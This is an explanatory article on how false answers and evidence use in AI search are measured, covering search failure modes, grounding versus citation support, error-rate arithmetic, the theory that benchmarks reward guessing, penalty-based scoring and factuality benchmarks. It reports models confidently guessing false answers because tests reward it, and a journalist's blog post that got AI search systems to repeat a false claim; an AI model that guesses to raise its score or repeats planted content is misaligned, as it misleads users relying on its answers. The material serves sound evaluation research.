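# Factuality in AI search: how false answers and the use of evidence are measured

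## What an AI search answer is and how it can be false

In AI search, a language model finds documents, usually on the web, and writes an answer from them. ChatGPT can do this, and so can Google, whose AI Overviews are short generated summaries above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than two billion users for those summaries. Deep research agents are slower systems that run many searches over minutes or hours and write a long report. Both kinds of system usually add citations, which are links to web pages presented as support for the text.

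Searching makes answers more accurate. In *Look It Up* (2025, updated with tests from August 2026), Kale asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 783 factual questions, once from memory and once with web search available. With search, OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 75.5% to 90.7% correct, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 41.4% to 74.7%. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. Even with search, no model got more than 71.4% of those right. Both companies have since released stronger models, but searches can still go wrong in much the same ways.

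### From question to cited answer

Suppose a parent in Australia asks, "My son is 14 and at secondary school. Can I still get the Child Care Subsidy?" According to a government web page, a child at secondary school qualifies only if they need supervision and are either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. So the answer is no, unless the son has a disability and needs supervision.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions built from 576 government pages in Australia, Canada and the United States. All the models had the same search tool. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% correctly. Five volunteers with an ordinary search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

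The first step is the choice between searching and answering from memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Without a search, the parent gets whatever rule the model learned in training, which may be out of date. Models differ greatly in how often they search. In the CIVI test, Gemini 3 Flash searched for 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 for at least 99%. The four models in Kale's test searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions whose answers had recently changed, and answered wrongly every time they did not search.

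If the system does search, the model turns the question into search queries. Google calls its method "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the system might also look up herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. ChatGPT may read the first results and then send narrower queries. If a query leaves out a detail, the answer can be wrong. Kale asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. One model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

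A search engine then ranks the matching pages, and the system opens some of them. Even a good query can lead to a bad choice of page. When asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model in Kale's test relied on a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president and named the wrong man. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes a question whose correct answer was a mosque, the Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results included three of the four web pages known to contain the evidence, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques instead and answered with the Faisal Mosque. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which classifies the causes of such failures, has a category for systems that rely on a title, a search snippet or a second-hand page without opening the original.

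Next the model reads what it has opened. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the subsidy page and asked when a child at secondary school could still qualify. The model reproduced the rule correctly, "13 or under" and "14 to 18 with disability", but then chose the option for children aged 13 to 18 who need supervision and left out the option for those aged 13 or under. The parent in our example would have believed that a 14-year-old without a disability qualifies.

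An AI search answer can accurately reflect a web page and still be false if the page is false. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post falsely claiming that he had a talent for eating hot dogs. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes how both then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. Futurism reports that this took less than 24 hours, and that Anthropic's Claude did not present the claim as true.

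Most answers draw on several pages, which the model has to combine. In the parent's case, it might take the age limit from the subsidy page and an income limit from a page about another benefit. The answer would then be false even though each part had a source. Pages can also disagree. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview that dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, while its cited pages gave both 2023 and 2024.

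The last part of an AI search answer is its citations. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they generate the response. The page linked beside a sentence therefore may not be the one the sentence came from. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to check the source.

Which of these steps causes the most failures depends on the test. Liu and colleagues reran every question a model had answered wrongly, with search switched off and the right page supplied. Averaged over the ten models, 34.5% of failures came from not searching and 37.6% from searches that missed the right page. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures persisted when it was given the page. In most of the remaining failures, the search had found the page and the model still answered wrongly, though it could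 answer correctly from the page alone. These figures may overstate the failures of search, because the method looks for the one page behind each question and ignores other pages that state the same rule. Still, Kale's annotators reached a similar result. They attributed at most 17.1% of any model's failed searches to misused evidence, and the rest to poor queries or poor sources.

Misreading was a bigger problem in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested agents on document collections instead of the open web. Of 3,273 errors, 35.7% involved the wrong document and 28.8% involved the right page but a wrong answer. Misreading made up a larger share of the stronger models' errors, as one would expect of systems that are good at finding the right page.

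### Factuality, grounding and citation support

An AI search answer can be checked for three separate things. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true. *Grounding* is whether the documents the model was given or found support it. *Citation support*, a narrower test, is whether the source cited for the statement supports it.

A statement can be true but ungrounded. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true, but the passage does not support it. Germain's hot dog example is the reverse case, a false statement that a source supports. A system can also read the right page and state the subsidy rule correctly, but then link to a page about fees that does not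 mention the rule.

An invented example illustrates all three checks. A town resident asks how to get a parking permit. The system finds the council's application page, its rules page and an old blog post, and writes an answer with five claims.

| Claim and cited page | The facts and the pages | True? | Grounded? | Citation supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents can apply online (application page) | Correct, and on the application page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
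| A permit costs £60 a year (blog post) | The blog gives £60, but the price is now £75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A household can have two permits (application page) | Correct, but only the rules page mentions it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The permit office is on Mill Street (rules page) | Correct, but on none of the three pages | Yes | No | No |
| Permits arrive within two days (application page) | The application page gives ten days, which is correct | No | No | No |

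Three of the five claims are true and three are grounded, but not the same three. Citations support only two of the claims, and one of those two is false. A tester who checked only the links would accept the wrong price and reject the correct address.

Studies usually make only some of these checks. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted on 4.1% and did not address the other 7.0% (the parts are rounded). The 11.0% figure measures grounding in the cited pages, so the share of false claims could be higher or lower. The credibility of the cited sites had almost no correlation with whether the claims matched them.

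Checking 98,020 claims by hand would take too long, so Xu and colleagues used a *grader model*, a language model that judges another model's output. Tests with short answers often rely on an *answer key*, the list of answers that the test treats as correct. Graders and answer keys are sometimes wrong. Developers report many of their results in a *system card*, a document describing the tests they ran on a model at release.

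### Counting by claim and by answer

The parking answer contains two false claims. Suppose the same system writes nine more answers of five claims each. Four of them contain one false claim each, and the other five contain none. The ten answers then contain six false claims out of 50, a *claim-level error rate* of 12%. But five of the ten answers contain at least one false claim, so the *response-level error rate* is 50%. Some testers count only answers with a major error, which gives a lower response-level rate.

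The gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer widens as answers get longer. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a claim-level rate of 2%, a report with 100 claims has an 87% chance of containing an error. The AI Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample averaged about 13 claims. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, nearly 80% of overviews would contain at least one. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the harder answers, so the real share is likely to be lower.

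The choice of rate also affects how large an improvement seems. Suppose a new version of the parking system corrects three of the four answers that had a single error. The claim-level rate falls from 12% to 6%, and the response-level rate from 50% to 20%. A developer could truthfully announce 50% fewer false claims or 60% fewer answers with an error. Both figures are *relative reductions*, the fall as a share of the old rate. A reader who saw only these figures would not know that one answer in five still contains a false claim.

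A system can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. An *abstention* is a reply that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models short questions drawn from Wikipedia, without search, and counted abstentions separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the questions and was wrong on 26.8% of those it answered. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4.1% and was wrong on 45.2% of those it answered. Because it declined so few, GPT-4o still answered 52.6% of all the questions correctly, against 31.6% for Llama. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and on whether a test penalises the two differently.

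### What "hallucination" means

Announcements about accuracy often use the word *hallucination*, which has no single agreed definition. In research on machine translation and summarisation, where the older use comes from, it means a statement that the source text does not support, even if the statement is true. The newer, looser meaning is a fluent statement that is false. The reply about Sherlock Holmes is correct, so it is a hallucination only in the older sense. The claim about Germain's hot dogs is a hallucination only in the newer sense, because it is false but its source supports it.

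Researchers have proposed conflicting definitions of hallucination. Bang and colleagues want to separate it from factuality. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given, so a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The paper with the Holmes example would keep one broad definition and require each test to specify what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. It questions what a claim such as "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures, which readers can't tell without those details.

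A cited page can support a statement that the model did not take from it, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The model may have produced the statement from memory and attached a page that happened to agree. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were to pages the model had not actually relied on for the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a rate of roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia, using different models and an added control. Checking the statement against the linked page does not reveal this problem, but a system that works this way may give the same answer after the page has changed. Tests of any AI search system should therefore measure both how often its answers are false and whether they came from the evidence.

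## Theory: why models guess when they do not know

Models that do not know an answer often state something false instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to both training and testing. Training on text produces errors even if all the text is true, and most tests then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. By "hallucination" they mean a plausible falsehood. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn.

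### Errors from true text

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the text of a very large collection. The result is called a base model. Developers then adjust this model in *post-training*, partly to reduce false statements. The argument about training concerns base models and assumes that the collection contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the true training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods, the model marks a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/*E*. Its rate of false output then obeys this bound:

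error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of true text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The bound follows from the two ways the model can get a quiz item wrong. If a falsehood is above the cut-off, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/*E* and so will sometimes generate it. If some true text is below the cut-off, a similar share of the model's output is also below it, to within δ. Valid statements in that low-probability output have a total probability of at most *V*/*E*, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, and the rest of that output is false. The bound includes a factor of 2 because true and false items each make up half the quiz.

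The same bound holds for answers to questions, where *V* is the largest number of valid replies to any question and *E* is the smallest number of false ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If δ is zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the quiz items will answer falsely at least 19.5% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

The quiz is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Other people's birthdays are no help in working out Kalai's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

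error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 20%, the next two terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time if δ is zero. With one million statements and the same *s*, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum error rate drops to 7.7%.

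The number of facts a model saw only once in training indicates how many it never saw, even though it may well have memorised the ones it saw once. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a large sample consists of birthdays mentioned only once, about a fifth of further birthdays will belong to people missing from the sample. A base model has learned from text that gives dates, so it gives dates for those people too.

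Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the false output rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the share of facts seen once because δ, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

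### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. Even a perfectly calibrated model will get about 20 of every 100 such statements wrong, and a reader who isn't shown its confidence can't tell which ones. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it states is almost certainly wrong.

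The δ in the bounds is a weaker measure of miscalibration, taken at a single cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to all the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to make that correction. A base model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated.

Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, which made a small model overconfident about the repeated facts and cut its false output by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition raised false output, but early repetition lowered it by 8–10%.

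A finished product can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could bring a model closer to this behavior, but the way developers test models discourages it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it does not know can expect about ten points and 3,640 false answers.

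Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of their paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

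The proof identifies the best strategy for taking such a test, but it does not show that real models guess because of the tests. That depends on whether developers train and select models for high scores. The training experiments described below are better evidence of how rewards change behaviour.

### A penalty for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining to answer scores 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right then scores *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets λ to *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes the average score for answering (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

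| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% chance of being right | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at 0.9. It needs good calibration to follow this rule. A model that gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, but is right only 60% of the time, would answer at 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

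With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both models would have scored higher by abstaining every time, although a model told about the penalty might have answered fewer questions.

Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests of AI ability to do so too, and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then adjust to the stated threshold and do best at every level. Otherwise, the best-scoring model depends on the size of the penalty, with heavier penalties favouring more cautious models.

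### What search changes

Search corrects errors about facts the model never learned, provided that a page states them. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday cannot pick the right date out of 365, but it can read the date on a page that gives it. Search helps less with errors of reasoning. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. Search also cannot help if the page is false, as with Germain's hot dog story, or if no page has the answer.

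A model that can search still has an incentive to guess when its search fails, because the proof about scoring applies to any model. Suppose a system faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of the 80 where its search succeeds, and a 5% chance on each of the 20 where it fails. If it abstains on those 20, it gets 76 right and 4 wrong on average. If it guesses, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong. Guessing therefore scores one point more under right-or-wrong grading, but if each wrong answer loses a point, abstaining scores 72 and guessing scores 54.

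Some evidence suggests that search makes models less willing to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" When the models could search Wikipedia, their average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average. The fall may not be due to test incentives, since irrelevant pages can also mislead a model. Models abstained more often when the search results indicated that the question had no answer.

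### Disputes over the assumptions

The bound on once-seen facts extends a paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this paper assumes every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, and counts whatever the source of the data contains as fact. These assumptions suit birthdays, but not facts that a model could work out from others. The 2025 quiz argument avoids this problem because a model that can infer the missing facts does well on the quiz, and the bound becomes small.

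Das and Srivastava keep the assumption of equal likelihood but show that calibration is not essential. In their framework, any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods. More data alone does not stop such a model from producing them. A miscalibrated model can avoid them only by repeating its training data, which may be why Miao and Kearns's repeated examples helped.

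A separate argument that hallucinations are inevitable comes from computability theory, where earlier results showed that every language model must fail on infinitely many inputs. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) prove that the probability of meeting such failures can still become negligible with enough good training data. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' bound, which also shrinks as fewer facts appear only once.

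Another objection is that many wrong answers are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models reproduce common human misconceptions, sometimes with confidence. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list errors in the training data as a separate cause. But this limits their remedy, because a model that is confident in a false answer will give it despite a penalty.

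### Training and grading with penalties

Several groups have tried training models with rewards that favour abstaining over answering wrongly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a positive reward for a right answer, zero for an abstention and a negative reward for a wrong answer. If abstentions and wrong answers scored the same, the model would have no reason to prefer abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that, after training, a small model that had rarely abstained did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. It mostly abstained where it would have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer from retrieved documents and penalises confident errors more heavily. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%.

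According to *KARL* (2026), fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often lead a model to abstain on every question. Early in training, the model gets so many questions wrong that abstaining earns more on average. Once it always abstains, every reply earns the same reward, so it stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. One fix is to score the model's reported confidence as well as rewarding correct answers.

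Teaching one model to obey different thresholds proved harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with the instruction from Kalai and colleagues and a random threshold each time, but how often the model refused hardly depended on the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) found a reason in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The training method takes several replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread. If half the replies are right and half wrong, rewards of 1 and −1 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 1 and −9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

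He and colleagues removed that division and limited the largest penalties. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers increased from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still below 90% when the target was 90%.

Without such training, a threshold in the instructions may do little. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, their responses still barely depended on the threshold, so poor estimates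 of their own accuracy were not the only problem.

Larger models do better but still perform poorly. Moon cites a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. A high abstention rate can therefore come from the wording of the instructions. To find out whether a model is weighing its chance of being right, a tester has to vary the threshold and see whether the answers change.

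## Short questions with known answers

The simplest tests of factuality check a model's answers to short questions against an answer key. Each answer makes one claim, so the claim-level and response-level error rates are the same. Most of these tests are *closed-book*, meaning the model answers from memory, without search or documents. They measure how many facts a model can recall and how often it guesses. Both matter in AI search, because a system relies on its memory when it doesn't search or finds nothing useful.

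### How testers choose the questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and later tests borrow much of its design. Human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so the annotators asked "which city" instead of "where". A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. A later check still suggested that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

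To make the test difficult, the annotators also looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. The scores are therefore low by design. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% right and o1-preview, the best model tested, got 42.7%. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection and got 28.9%.

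*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers drew from the original SimpleQA and cleaned because some answers in the key were wrong. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. With 1,000 questions, a score of about 70% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview are too close to rank the two models. OpenAI's PersonQA applies the same method to publicly available facts about people.

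A newer test, AA-Omniscience, covers professional knowledge instead of trivia. Its original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The researchers, who work for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove the poor ones. For example, the agent added the court and the year to a vague question about a contract law case so that it could be answered, and dropped a question about when a documentation page was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

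In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models have not changed. If a model gets 600 of 6,000 questions wrong, for example, its error rate is 10%, but if the testers then drop 3,000 questions that it got right, its error rate becomes 20%. Error rates from different tests, or from different versions of one test, are therefore not comparable.

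### How replies are marked

A grader model compares the reply with the answer key. In SimpleQA, it marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because the added claim contradicts the key even though it is hedged.

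AA-Omniscience has a fourth mark, for partly correct replies. For example, one question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The instructions also tell the model to answer only if it is confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. Moon's experiments showed that such wording can greatly change how often a model abstains, so its error rate may differ between two tests only because their instructions differ.

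### Five measures from one set of answers

Let *c* be the number of correct replies, *p* the partly correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones, *a* the abstentions and *N* the total. Testers combine these counts in several ways, and they call more than one of the results an "error rate" or "hallucination rate".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the counts for AA-Omniscience as percentages. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 26.6%. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, answered 20.9% incorrectly and abstained on 5.7%, which leaves 73.4% correct. Anthropic reports no partly correct replies, so *p* is zero here.

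| Measure | Formula | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c*/*N* | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Incorrect rate | *i*/*N* | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | *i*/(*c* + *p* + *i*) | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" | *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*) | 49.9% | 78.6% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N* | 20.4 | 52.5 |

Sonnet 5 is wrong 26.5%, 36% or 50% of the time, depending on the measure. The incorrect rate is the chance that a question leads to a false answer, and Anthropic calls it the most direct measure of factual hallucination. The error rate among attempted answers is the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which is what a person reading the answer would want to know.

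The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or giving a partly correct one, on the questions it did not get right. Mythos 5 looks much worse than Sonnet 5 on this measure, although it gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones, because it missed few questions but guessed on most of those.

A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned something. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, it gets 60 right, and the rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, although the number of false answers hasn't changed.

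*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis launched the test, uses "hallucination" in more than one sense. Its headline finding, that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer", compares incorrect replies with correct ones, as the net score does. The article's hallucination rate has a different denominator.

The net score deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so a model that abstained on every question would score zero. In the original test, a score of zero would have put it fourth out of 36 models.

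SimpleQA's summary score, the F-score, is easier to exploit. It is the harmonic mean (an average that gives more weight to the lower figure) of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. This equals 2*c*/(*N* + *c* + *i*) for *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers to *N* questions. A guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right. GPT-4o had a similar F-score of 38.4%, but it answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly, against 36.1% for Claude. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Claude would have scored −7.2 and GPT-4o −22.6. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest such a penalty as the alternative, which Jackson and colleagues adopted for AA-Omniscience.

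None of these measures accounts for how confident the model was in each answer. Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and found that models consistently overstated it. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and recorded how often its most frequent answer came up. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly equalled the accuracy of the answer. How often a model repeats an answer may therefore be a better guide to the model's reliability than the confidence it states.

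### Fewer wrong answers through abstention

A newer model can make fewer errors simply by abstaining more often. Sonnet 5 answered 26.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 35.0% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. This was mainly because Sonnet 5 abstained on 26.6% of the questions, while Sonnet 4.6 abstained on roughly 16%. Sonnet 4.6's net score of 14 implies that it got about 49% of the questions right, slightly more than Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that its monitoring had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, which may have affected these results.

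Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstained less than Mythos 5 and so gave both more right and more wrong answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Its net score of 57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, as one would expect if it was right about half the time on the extra questions it attempted. The change is an improvement for users who would rather have a doubtful answer than none, but it probably makes the model worse for those who act on answers without checking them.

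These figures come from the published part of AA-Omniscience, on which Mythos 5 scored slightly more than 57. The card for Sonnet 5 gives Mythos 5 a score of 53. Comparing Mythos 5.1's 57 with that earlier 53 would wrongly suggest a gain.

### The most accurate model and the most cautious one

When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, but it got only 16% of the questions right. These figures imply that Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Haiku abstained far more often, but among the replies marked either right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

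Scores have since risen a great deal. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The difference between Fable's accuracy and its net score implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, must then be about 57%.

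Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate covers only the questions it did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions. It must also have answered fewer correctly than Fable 5.2, which had the three highest net scores at different effort settings. With an accuracy above about 66%, Gemini 4 Carbon would have ranked in the top three.

Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of one point, Fable 5.2 is ahead. With the nine-point penalty that corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, the same replies from Fable 5.2 would score about −29, less than if it had always abstained. Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 30% of the questions right. Either model might have answered differently if its instructions had mentioned the heavier penalty.

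A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the board, at 8%. The most accurate model also does not usually have a low rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in an earlier round Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis counts the two measures separately in its overall index of AI ability and gives accuracy twice the weight.

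### Adding search

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released FACTS, a suite of four tests, two of which use short questions. FACTS Parametric is closed-book and has 2,104 questions, such as "Who played harmonica on 'The Rockford Files' theme song?" Every answer is in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use for training. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same web search tool. Many of its questions require several searches. To answer one, the model must identify three Olympic boxers from their opponents and the Games they competed in, then add up the boxers' birth years.

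Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on both. These are some of the results:

| Model | FACTS Parametric (no search) | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
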